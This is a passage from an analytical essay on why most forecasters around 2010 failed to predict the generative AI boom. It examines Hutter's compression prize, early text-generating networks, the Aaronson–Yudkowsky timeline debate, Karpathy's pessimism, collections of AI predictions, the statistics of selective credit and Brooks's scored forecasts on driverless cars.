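| Abilities | Mostly wrong: he concentrated on robots that do chores | Partly right: talking companions, teachers and translators | Partly right: basic language, but no essays, pictures or programs |
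| Order | Partly right: proofs before manual skill, but housework before conversation | Mostly wrong: hardware and medicine were to change as fast as software | No clear forecast |
| Mass use | Partly right: for everyone, but as robots | Right | No clear forecast |

Kurzweil best predicted mass use and Legg best predicted the method, but neither did well on the other's subject. A reader in 2010 who combined their forecasts would have expected deep generative models to become everybody's tutor and companion, which is fairly close to what happened. But that reader would have found nothing in the forecasts to show that these two should be combined and the nanotubes, the lizard robots and the brain's reward system discarded. None of the three forecasters identified next-word prediction as the way to build such systems. Looking back in 2020, Branwen asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively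 that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did, and answered, "Not that I know of."

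## What AI researchers expected around 2010, and why most missed it

Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg all overlooked next-word prediction, but a few computer scientists were already working on it when those forecasts were circulating, and some had built programs that wrote text. Their work makes them look like better forecasters than they were, because researchers often spend years on a method without expecting much of it. We therefore need to record what they built separately from what they expected.

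### Text prediction as compression

In August 2006 Marcus Hutter, a theorist of machine intelligence who was then supervising Shane Legg's doctorate, offered €50,000 in prizes to people who could compress part of Wikipedia better than existing programs did. The file held the first 100 million characters of a copy of the English edition, and contestants had to shrink it so that a program could restore every character exactly. The best program at the time got it down to about 18.3 million bytes, or 1.47 bits per character. Each 1% improvement on the record earned €500. Hutter thought that good compression requires much the same abilities as intelligence, and he intended the Hutter Prize to speed up AI research.

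His argument depends on an exact link between compression and prediction. A program reads the text so far and gives a probability to every word that could come next. A method called arithmetic coding starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible word a slice as wide as its probability. The slice for the word that actually comes next becomes the new interval, which the program divides up for the following word. At the end of the text, the interval's width is the product of the probabilities given to the words that occurred. The compressed file is a number inside that interval. To recover the text, the decompressor runs the same predictor and, at each step, chooses the word whose slice contains the number.

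Halving the width of the interval costs one more bit, so a word to which the program gave probability *p* takes up

$$\text{code length} = -\log_2 p \ \text{ bits}$$

Given "once upon a", a good predictor might assign "time" a probability of 0.9, so the word takes −log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits to encode. With a poor predictor that assigns it 0.01, the word takes 6.64 bits. Apart from the base of the logarithm, the average code length over a long text is the error that engineers reduce when they train a language model, so training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text.

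Compressing text well requires intelligence because a program needs fewer bits to encode what it can predict. If the text contains "17 + 25 =", a program that can add will give almost all its probability to 42 and need almost no bits to encode the answer. A program that can predict only that a two-digit number comes next has to choose among about a hundred possibilities, which takes over six bits. Knowledge of geography, physics and people's motives also helps with prediction in parts of an encyclopedia.

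Sums are rare, though. If one turns up every 100,000 characters, the text around it takes about 147,000 bits at the 2006 rate, so learning to add would shrink the file by less than 0.005%. Contestants for Hutter's prize had more to gain from working on spelling and Wikipedia's formatting. Gwern Branwen similarly argues in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that GPT models memorise an enormous number of facts before they learn to reason, because reasoning only occasionally helps predict the next word.

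The rules also practically excluded scaling, the approach that eventually worked, though Hutter had picked the right objective 11 years before the transformer. The decompressor's size counted towards the total, so anyone who trained a large network on other text would have had to count its weights. The program also had to finish within hours on an ordinary computer. The early winners used PAQ, a family of compressors that combine the predictions of many small models, using a small neural network to weight them.

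### Networks that drew digits and wrote sentences

Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 2015 *Nature* review, had worked since the 1980s on networks that generate data. In 2006 he, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, which describes a network that could recognize and generate handwritten digits. They trained it one layer at a time. The training rule adjusted the weights to make real digits more probable and the digits the network generated less so. To generate a 4, the user switched on the label for 4, let the top two layers settle into a pattern that fitted the label, and passed that pattern down through the other layers to a grid of 784 pixels. The same network misclassified 1.25% of the test digits.

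Hinton mainly wanted generation as a step towards recognition, as the title of his 2007 article, *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images*, shows. A network that could draw a 4 had presumably learned what makes something a 4, and could then learn the labels from fewer examples. He did not suggest that the public would want the network's pictures, which at 28 by 28 pixels were too small to appeal to them.

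Ilya Sutskever, James Martens and Hinton came much closer to the later language models with *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2011). Their recurrent network read text one character at a time and, after each character, updated a memory made up of 1,500 numbers. Each of the 86 possible characters changed the memory in its own way. A separate table of weights for every character would have required 86 × 1,500<sup>2</sup>, or about 194 million, weights, so the researchers built the tables from shared parts, which reduced the total to about 4.9 million. Because the ordinary training signal in recurrent networks fades quickly as it travels back through the text, they also used a training method that takes account of how the slope of the error changes as the weights change.

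Training took five days on eight high-end graphics cards. The network, which wrote one character at a time, learned to spell, to produce short stretches of grammatical text and to close brackets it had opened some way back. But what it wrote made little sense. It continued the opening "The meaning of life is" with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction" and soon became incoherent.

On text from Wikipedia, the network needed 1.60 bits per character. The best earlier single model needed 1.66, but PAQ, an elaborate compressor, needed only 1.51. So anyone who judged by the scores in 2011 would have favored PAQ over the neural network.

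Sutskever and his colleagues claimed that their network was the largest application of a recurrent network so far. They also suggested that brute force alone might do considerably better, with millions of units and billions of connections. Nine years later OpenAI, which Sutskever had helped to found, released GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, about 36,000 times as many as the 2011 network. Sutskever and his colleagues had made a good guess about the method, but they predicted only "an even higher standard of performance" at modelling text. They gave no probability and did not mention essays, programs or chatbots.

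None of this work, including Hutter's contest and the papers from Hinton's group, predicted when a boom would come. In May 2023 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further. He was speaking from memory and about human-level AI, but he was not claiming to have expected the boom. His work would have been an excellent clue for a forecaster in 2011, though he does not seem to have made the forecast himself.

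### Aaronson's few thousand years

Scott Aaronson, who asked his readers in 2023 whether they had foreseen the boom, had left an unusually clear record of his own opinion in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). Responding to Kurzweil's 2005 book, he gave five reasons for not spending his life on the subject. Three of them don't concern the date: the goal might turn out to be the wrong one, other clever people were already thinking about it, and civilisation might collapse first.

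Aaronson's two reasons about timing came from his own career. Theoretical computer scientists get used to problems they can state precisely but have no idea how to solve, and they learn to look for an easier question that somebody has to answer first. Aaronson had also done some AI research. At 12 he tried to write a program that would pass for human in conversation and, by his account, got stuck on the part meant to understand the question. He later programmed football-playing robots at Cornell and studied machine learning at Berkeley. He concluded from this experience that human-level AI probably needed "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

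Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking ignorance for knowledge. He argued that when nobody knows how to build something, it feels very hard, so people conclude it must be far away. He claimed that flight and atomic energy had seemed fifty years off or impossible both a century and five years before they were achieved. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, objected that people have reached few goals through centuries of steady work and practically none through millennia of it. Both were good objections to the length of Aaronson's estimate, but neither gave a reason to expect chatbots.

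The following year, Yudkowsky and Aaronson returned to the disagreement in *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on Bloggingheads.tv*. Yudkowsky expected an AI smart enough to improve itself within one to ten decades, probably nearer to one. Aaronson said that a few thousand years seemed more reasonable. When Yudkowsky pressed him, Aaronson said he had given the figure only to show that his "uncertainty is in the exponent", and that the wait could be anywhere from hundreds of years to tens of thousands. He mentioned that researchers in the 1960s had thought computer vision would make a good summer project for a student, and said that AI was competing with a billion years of evolution.

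Yudkowsky suggested that Aaronson had based his figure of 5,000 years on a feeling, choosing a span of time that felt as impressive as the difficulty of building intelligence. Aaronson said this was basically correct.

But taking uncertainty in the exponent literally gives a very different answer from "a few thousand years". Suppose somebody in 2009 thinks the wait could be anything from 10 to 10,000 years and gives equal probability to each factor of ten. A third of the probability then falls between 10 and 100 years, and about 4% falls before the end of 2022. Aaronson's range of hundreds to tens of thousands of years excludes the first century, so although he was uncertain how many centuries it would take, he was quite confident it would take at least one.

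Yudkowsky had his own rule for turning ignorance into a date, which was to expect the rest of the work to take about as long as the work so far. One way to make it precise is to assume that the present is a random moment in the whole effort. If the effort has already lasted *T* years, the probability of waiting more than another *r* years is

$$P(\text{wait} > r) = \frac{T}{T+r}$$

By 2009, AI had been a field for 53 years, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, so the rule gives an even chance of human-level AI by 2062 and a 20% chance by 2022. Machines that merely converse should have had a somewhat better chance, since a human-level machine could also converse. The rule works well enough as a check on the estimate of "a few thousand years", but nobody should trust it very far. Aaronson pointed out that the distribution behind it doesn't properly exist, because its total probability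 is infinite, and Yudkowsky admitted that a person who follows the rule will still be predicting a long wait two days before success.

Aaronson did better on how AI would arrive. Yudkowsky had written about nine people in a basement who discover the right mathematics and suddenly produce a superintelligence. Aaronson thought AI was more likely to come from a large, visible effort, with many intermediate stages and some warning. He proposed ant-level and frog-level machines as milestones, and Yudkowsky replied that AI had already passed the ant level. The generative boom did come from a large industry in public stages, though none of those stages resembled a frog-level machine.

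Readers at the time disagreed about whether the long estimate was sensible. In the comments on Aaronson's post *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, one asked what people could do that computers could not do within 20 years. Another thought that even thousands of years might be too short for a superintelligence, which would have to test its ideas by experiment. A third wrote that recent progress had come mostly from statistics and clever brute-force search, which was nowhere near enough to reproduce human creativity. He described the recent progress quite well, but he wrongly assumed that more statistics would never produce anything people would call creative.

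### Yudkowsky's doubts about neural networks

Yudkowsky was closer on timing than Aaronson, but he did not have neural networks in mind. In a 2008 essay, *Failure by Analogy*, he made fun of people who build a large, tangled network because the brain is large and tangled, and then wait for intelligence to emerge. He argued that resembling the brain in one respect does not guarantee resembling it in another. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, published the same year, he added that neural networks are a poor basis for an AI that has to be safe, because their users cannot tell how they reach a decision.

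People who now say that Yudkowsky dismissed neural networks tend to conflate these two arguments. He was right that nobody should have expected a network to work merely because it looked like a brain, and the 2011 text network offered much better evidence than that resemblance did. His complaint about opacity also holds up fairly well, since researchers still understand only part of what happens inside large networks. But neither argument showed that such networks would be slow to arrive, and he was wrong to expect that they would be.

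Yudkowsky told Aaronson that he saw AI mainly as a software problem rather than a hardware one. In his 2023 post, Aaronson says that Yudkowsky seemed to expect somebody to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI, and counts it in his own favour that nobody did. He gives himself a little too much credit, because the missing key was a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's route to AI, and Aaronson had treated it as a reason to doubt every other route too. Still, anyone who took Yudkowsky's advice in 2009 would have looked for a breakthrough in the theory of intelligence and paid little attention to graphics cards.

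### Karpathy's photograph

Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, gave the most concrete argument for pessimism. Andrej Karpathy was then a doctoral student at Stanford and later became one of the first members of OpenAI. His post is subtitled "we are really, really far away", and his blog index dates it to 22 October 2012. The ImageNet organisers presented the deep network that had won their contest that same month, so the best early clue was more or less available to him when he wrote.

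The post is about a photograph in which a man weighs himself while Barack Obama, behind him, secretly presses on the scale with one foot. People get the joke in about half a second. To do so, they have to work out which figures are real and which are reflections in mirrors, recognise the scale from a few white pixels, and know that pressing on it raises the reading. They also have to realise that the man cannot see the foot, guess that he will dislike the result, and understand why the onlookers are already laughing. The joke is funnier because the culprit is the president.

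The leading programs of 2012 gave a whole photograph one label or drew boxes around objects in it. Karpathy called the state of the field "pathetic" compared with the task. He didn't believe people who argued that a clever learning algorithm and a lot more images, video and perhaps text would be enough. He thought the field lacked many crucial pieces, and that getting training data in the right form would be among the hardest. He also thought computers might need bodies and years of experience of the world before they could understand such a scene.

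Karpathy's expectations about both bodies and data turned out to be wrong in important ways. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) includes an example in which the model explains a visual joke about a smartphone with an old-fashioned monitor plug in its charging port. OpenAI chose the example, so it doesn't show how often the model would have failed, but the model explained the joke without having a body or a childhood. A system can learn much of what it needs to know about bathroom scales and vanity from text, because people have written about both at length. Karpathy was right that obtaining suitable data would be a central problem, but he didn't expect so much of it to be on the internet already.

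Karpathy's example was already well known when *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024) returned to it. The photograph shows Obama playing the trick on his trip director, Marvin Nicholson, in a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas. Karpathy's list of things that any viewer understands had mistakenly placed them in a hallway. Re-testing with this photograph provides only weak evidence, because the picture and Karpathy's explanation of it had been online for 12 years and a model trained on the web may have read the answer.

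Broader tests give more mixed results. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran et al., 2026) tested general-purpose models on standard computer vision tasks. None came close to the best specialist systems on any task, though the researchers considered them respectable generalists. The models were notably better at tasks about what things are than at tasks about shape and space, where newer reasoning models such as o3 had improved. These models are no longer the latest, but the pattern is nearly the opposite of what Karpathy's post would lead a reader to expect. He began with the layout of the room and worked up to the joke, as if a machine would have to master the first before attempting the second.

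Karpathy had underestimated neural networks before. In April 2011 he hand-sorted some images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Programs were then about 80% accurate, and he guessed that improving on this would be hard, though they might eventually reach 85–90%. They had reached 95% by 2015, and he added a note saying how wrong he had been. By then he had also changed his mind about learning from raw data. In May 2015 he published *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, a popular guide to networks that learn text one character at a time and then generate poetry, mathematics and code.

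### The reasons people gave afterwards

Aaronson's 2023 post drew 275 comments, several of them from well-known researchers who admitted that they had not foreseen the boom. They gave different reasons, some better than others.

Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, said that in 2010 his field thought it understood learning reasonably well, and that its theory suggested such progress should be impossible with any foreseeable method. The theory concerned the gap between a program's errors on its training examples and its errors on new ones. Roughly speaking, if *d* measures how flexible a model is and *n* is the number of examples, a standard result says that the gap is unlikely to exceed something proportional to

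$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

When a network has far more weights than examples, this number is so large that the guarantee is useless. Researchers tended to conclude that such a network would memorise its examples and fail on new ones.

Belkin's explanation fits the mood of the time, but the theory never implied that conclusion. It gives only an upper limit on the gap, and the gap can be small even when the limit is very high. There was also evidence against the conclusion in 2010. The largest digit reader built by Cireşan and his colleagues had about 200 weights for every original training image and still beat the published record, though it also trained on distorted copies of those images. The objection is also weaker for text, which is plentiful. The 2011 network had fewer than five million weights and trained on tens of millions of characters. Learning theory explains why theorists were discouraged,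 but since most engineers don't wait for a theorem before trying something, it can't explain why so few people tried the experiment.

Gary Drescher, an AI researcher, missed the boom for a different reason. He used to think there were a few plausible routes to AI: reverse-engineering the brain, building a program that learns as an infant does (which he had tried in the 1980s), writing out human knowledge by hand, or simulating evolution. Language models were not among them. In hindsight he sees them as a hybrid, in which people had already written out the knowledge in ordinary language and the network translates it into a form a machine can use.

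This is probably the best explanation. It accounts for Yudkowsky's search for a key, Legg's focus on the brain and Karpathy's worry about embodiment, since all three had a route in mind and judged progress by it. It also fits the neglect of the Hutter Prize, which looked like a contest for file-compression hobbyists. But it describes the mistake better than it explains it. Drescher's list was reasonable in 2010, and a forecaster could still have added "something else" as a fifth entry without knowing what that would be.

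Ernest Davis, an AI researcher at New York University, said that he had not foreseen the boom in 2010, 2016 or 2019, and that his record was dismal in general. In about 1988 he was perfectly confident that nothing like YouTube would ever exist, because he didn't realise how far bandwidth could grow. His mistake suggests that people treat a technology's current limits as permanent even when those limits are changing fast. Another commenter made the same point about chess. Programs that simply searched through moves were weak in the 1960s and 1970s, so people tried to make them understand strategy, but by the 1990s faster computers and many small improvements had made search good enough to beat the world champion. This explanation fits 2019 less well, because OpenAI had already published GPT-2 and there was evidence that the limit was moving, yet Davis, like most people, was still unconvinced.

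Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was torn over Kurzweil's forecasts. Some seemed to him to rest on little more than the idea that some things grow exponentially, so this will too. Yet many had come true, certainly more than Norvig's own, and over time he leaned towards trusting them. Aaronson defends himself on similar grounds, saying that the few people who did predict the boom also made predictions so absurdly precise that they could hardly have had a sound method. Their reluctance is understandable, since anyone who accepted all of Kurzweil's forecasts would have expected a good deal that never happened. But a bad argument for a conclusion isn't evidence against it, and critics who dismissed Kurzweil's reasoning should have returned to their own estimates rather than defaulting to "centuries".

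Aaronson also remembers having the right idea. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, got a lot of publicity for supposedly passing the Turing test. Aaronson thought a program trained on all the text on the internet ought to be vastly better. He wondered why the experts were not trying this and assumed they had a good reason.

Training GPT-3 would have been impractical in 2014. A good graphics card then managed about 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second, so a thousand of them running at full speed would have needed nearly two years, and the transformer did not exist yet. But a program far short of GPT-3 could have beaten Eugene Goostman, and experts soon began to try. In 2015 Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google published *A Neural Conversational Model*, which describes a chatbot that learned from film subtitles and helpdesk conversations.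 Aaronson's case suggests that outsiders can have the right idea and drop it out of politeness to experts who have not had it. If a theory discourages the experts, and the experts discourage the outsiders, then general agreement that something won't work is much weaker evidence than it seems.

All these explanations come from memory, more than ten years later, and a good explanation is easy to find once everyone knows the answer. Gwern Branwen recalls that researchers first saw GPT-3 as a disappointing waste of computing power, then six months later were scrambling to explain that they had predicted it all along. His recollection needs the same caution, but he also published forecasts that readers can check. In 2022 he expected the big technology companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly. After ChatGPT came out, he marked this as his most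 important wrong prediction.

One of Aaronson's commenters remembers foreseeing the boom by about 2012. He says he lacked only the funding, and he believes he would have invented the transformer's central mechanism. He may be right, but nobody can check. Another reader quoted what he wrote on LessWrong in 2010. He argued then that the human genome holds only about 770 megabytes, so a small group might find a fairly simple human-like learning algorithm and run it on a cluster of consumer-grade machines. He set no date, and he says he certainly did not expect anything like ChatGPT. His comment is less impressive than the first, but it is much better evidence because it rests on a written record from the time. Admissions of failure, such as Davis's, also deserve more trust than claims of success, since people have less reason to invent them.

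### Who has to prove what

Aaronson says in his defence that he knew of no trend that anyone could reliably extend to human-level AI, and that even in hindsight he knows of no principle from which he could have predicted the boom. He thinks his mistake was to demand proof from people who said that AI would change dramatically, but not from people who said that it wouldn't. He concludes that nobody should use radical ignorance "as an excuse to default, in practice," to the guess that things will stay much as they are.

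One of his readers, Alex K, disagreed. He wrote that not everything will stay the same, but any particular thing is much more likely to stay roughly the same than to change radically. In 2009 he had thought AI was decades away, and he considers that a reasonable forecast that happened to be wrong. Another reader pointed out that people had been predicting AI for decades and had nearly always been wrong. Forecasters who gave every prediction of dramatic change equal treatment would have had to take many failed predictions seriously.

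They are right that most specific predictions of upheaval deserve a low probability. But Aaronson's estimate of "a few thousand years" left practically no room for human-level AI within his lifetime, and he had no evidence that could justify such confidence. He told another reader that he was still very uncertain about the exponent, and that he should have acknowledged a strong possibility of rapid change within a decade or two and thought through what it would mean.

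## Collections of published predictions and the problem of selective credit

One of Aaronson's readers complained that people had been predicting AI for decades and had nearly always been wrong. The reader was presumably relying on remembered predictions, and people tend to remember the outrageous ones. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a much longer list of predictions, although its most striking result came from a misread spreadsheet.

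### Ninety-five dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled the list for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala took this to mean a machine whose thinking is comparable to a person's. We can therefore learn about the generative boom from the list only indirectly, by seeing how people come up with dates.

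Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, either the midpoint of a range or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance. If a forecaster had predicted only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date without adjusting it. These rules were reasonable, but they could move a date a long way. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that a person who expects AI "in about 100 years" and one who expects it "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, but his rules could date their predictions 50 years apart.

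The experts' dates often differed by 50 years. The only visible pattern was a cluster of dates 16 to 25 years after the prediction, which included 21 of the 62 "expert" predictions and 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones. A date in that range is convenient because it is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too far away for anyone to refute during the forecaster's current career. An honest forecaster could also choose such a date, though, and Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster only weak evidence that experts prefer that range.

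A habit like this can produce hits. Anyone who said "15 to 25 years" between 1997 and 2007 gave a range that includes 2022, regardless of what they knew about computers. Legg's 2009 prediction of 2025 was 16 years ahead, which also falls within 15 to 25 years.

According to a different theory, the Maes-Garreau law, people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and how far away they predicted AI to be.

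Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and they clustered in much the same way as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that newer predictions might well share the old ones' faults. This comparison is weak because only short-range predictions had had time to fail. For example, a 1990 prediction that AI would arrive in 2040 could not yet have been proved wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala's stronger argument depended little on their data. Experts judge well when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right, but those who forecast human-level AI are predicting a single event and get no feedback for decades. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind, which takes work and money, from insight, which takes an idea that nobody has had yet. Project managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but hardly anyone tries to predict when an insight will come. Their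 example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then more than 150 years old. On this view, people who predict a date for AI by extrapolating computing power are assuming that only grind remains. The generative AI boom needed insights such as the transformer as well as the grind that made up most of the work on GPT-3.

### The wrong column

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', which suggested that AI researchers knew nothing useful about timing. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public spreadsheet had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. It had eight columns for the method behind each prediction, such as a causal model or a philosophical argument. One of these, "expert authority", was marked for 62 predictions, exactly the number of supposed experts. Sotala thought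 this column must have been mistaken for a record of who was an expert.

"Expert authority" apparently meant that an expert was relying on intuition, or that a non-expert was relying on experts. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert. Marcus Hutter was counted as a non-expert, and Brad Darrach, a magazine journalist, as an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and three others appeared in both groups. Grace saw only about ten clearly misplaced entries among the 95, so the column was related to expertise, but too loosely to support the finding.

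Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the forecasters' fields. "AGI researchers" here are people who work specifically on general AI.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups look different, but Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages are consistent with 7 of 13 predictions by AGI researchers being 10–25 years ahead, compared with 6 of 22 by other AI researchers, 7 of 15 by futurists and 1 of 8 by the rest. If those counts are right, 13 of the first two groups' 35 predictions were in that range. If those 13 were distributed at random among the 35, the AGI researchers would have seven or more of them about one time in nine.

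In AI Impacts' cleaned version of the list, which has 65 predictions, the median date predicted since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Even a firmer difference would not show which group was right. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* suggests that some groups may have more information, or that only optimists may enter certain fields. Grace's correction removed a reason to think expertise was useless, but nobody has shown from this list that expertise helps.

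### Has the field always over-promised?

In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser, who was investigating AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined the complaint that AI researchers had repeatedly over-promised. If they had, forecasters might have to discount the optimism of the time. He read several histories of the field and looked up the original sources of many famous predictions.

He found one clear peak of optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to 1973. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would start an explosive development in science in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent" machine to about 1994. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40.

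Some of the worst quotations from that period are unreliable, though. In 1970 Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Marvin Minsky, another founder, had promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" in the same article. Simon did write in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face.

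Researchers became more cautious after about 1973. Wang and Potter found only three dated forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on a narrow task. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn each other about it. The claim that the field always over-promises human-level AI thus depends mostly on one long episode, which is a poor basis for discounting the field's forecasts in general.

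Muehlhauser advised against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the collected forecasts. By his count, 46 of the 65 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. MIRI, which commissioned the search, had also created the website that published most of those interviews. Searchers who knew more people in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts. Most early researchers published no date, so their views can't appear in a list of dated forecasts. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, for example, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future".

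People who volunteer a date also tend to give an early one. AI Impacts found that the dates in public statements were roughly a decade earlier than those in surveys of similar people. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, AI Impacts guesses that choosing forecasters from optimistic groups has a larger effect, of about two decades.

Muehlhauser also considered whether he would have believed the early hype. He thought he might well have after fewer than 15 hours of study, but probably not after more than 40, especially once he could read a 1965 critique by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. He admitted that he could not know, because he already knew how the next 50 years had gone when he read Dreyfus.

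### Twenty guessers

Credit is selective too. After a surprise, people look for somebody who saw it coming, and with enough forecasters they will find one. Suppose 20 people each have a 10% chance of naming about the right date by luck. Each misses with probability 0.9, so the chance that at least one of them hits is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

If 20 people each have a 10% chance of guessing the date correctly, two will be right on average, and the chance that at least one is right is 88%. If one of the 20 had real insight and a 50% chance, that figure would rise only to 93%, so the fact that someone was right is almost no evidence that anyone had insight. The calculation assumes independent guesses. If all 20 people had copied their date from the same price curve, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one was right would be 10%.

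A forecaster who got a date right still deserves some credit. Suppose that one forecaster in 20 has insight, and that those with insight get each date right half the time, while everyone else does so a tenth of the time. A correct date is then five times as likely to come from a given forecaster if they have insight, so it multiplies the odds that they have it by five, from 1:19 to 5:19. A miss multiplies those odds by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

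| Record | Chance that the forecaster has insight |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 5% |
| One hit | 21% |
| Two independent hits | 57% |
| Three independent hits | 87% |
| Three hits and seven misses | 10% |

The last two rows could describe the same person. An admirer who hears only about the hits will have 87% confidence in the forecaster, when the full record supports only 10%. The hits also have to be independent, because two correct dates derived from the same price curve are little more evidence than one.

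Stated reasons help because a lucky guesser has to get them right too. If forecasters must also name the method, and there are five plausible ones, a guesser with a 10% chance of getting the date right has a 2% chance of getting both right. The chance that at least one of the 20 gets both right is then 33%. Reasons also let other people check a forecast early. If someone said in 2010 that large neural networks would succeed first, readers could have checked that reasoning against the 2012 ImageNet result.

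Researchers who study predictions can make the same selection error. When Armstrong and colleagues included Dreyfus among their 2014 case studies and praised his foresight, a reader objected that they had picked him because he had turned out to be partly right.

Correctly predicting an extreme outcome may even be a sign of poor forecasting ability. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) defines ability as average accuracy over a wide range of forecasts. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. People who overreact to a single signal predict them often, and so get more of them right. *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that in the *Wall Street Journal*'s surveys of economic forecasters, those closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. Contrarians gained their reputations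 from one or two big successes, though they were usually wrong.

If an event happens in one year out of ten, a forecaster who gives it a 90% chance every year will call it correctly when it comes but have an average Brier score of 0.73, where lower is better. A forecaster who gives it a 10% chance every year will miss it but average 0.09.

This applies only partly to AI. New figures for interest rates and inflation come out every quarter, so the consensus about them has been corrected many times. In 2010 the consensus about neural networks had been corrected very little, so departing from it was less suspicious. A person can also understand one subject well and forecast badly on all the others.

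### A list with the misses left in

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who began studying AI in 1976, has kept the kind of record needed for the calculation. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In this year's review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says that they have held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 probably thought him very pessimistic.

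He answers the question of whether he foresaw language models with "No and yes". He had predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that somebody had already written the key paper. The transformer paper had come out in June 2017, so he was right about the paper. He did not foresee that the big thing would be language models, and he says he was lucky on the date. A strict scorer might count even the date as wrong, because ChatGPT was released a month before 2023 began.

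Brooks grades his own predictions, as Kurzweil did. He has added a "hemming and hawing" category for achievements that look like what people promised but depend on undisclosed human help, which gives him some room to grade himself generously. But he has not changed the predictions' original wording, so readers can grade them for themselves.

### Driverless cars

Many of Brooks's 2018 predictions concerned cars, because promises about driverless cars had become extravagant. In September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Brooks (2022) recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that the public had come to fear that truck-driving jobs would soon disappear.

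Musk's forecast failed outright, but Brin's was closer. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, about three years later than Brin had predicted.

Progress after that was uneven. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise suspended its service in late 2023, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian, and GM closed it in December 2024. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo was running in 14 cities by September 2026. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 357,000 a week, though its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

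Whether the optimists have been proved right depends on what they meant by "self-driving car". Brooks points out that the term originally meant a car that a family could own and send anywhere, with no driver on board or at a remote desk. Waymo runs taxis in bounded areas, which it was still expanding in October 2026, when it added nearly 250 square miles in five cities, by Lambert's count (2026). Its cars also sometimes need help from people. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent staff so many requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights that the replies fell behind and stationary cars blocked junctions.

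Sceptics have made mistakes too. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) treated the doubters as vindicated after the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets, a verdict that looks premature less than three years later. The column also quoted Brooks's warning that another AI winter might be just around the corner. None had come by late 2026, but the warning can't be scored as wrong because he said only that there "may" be one.

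### Radiologists

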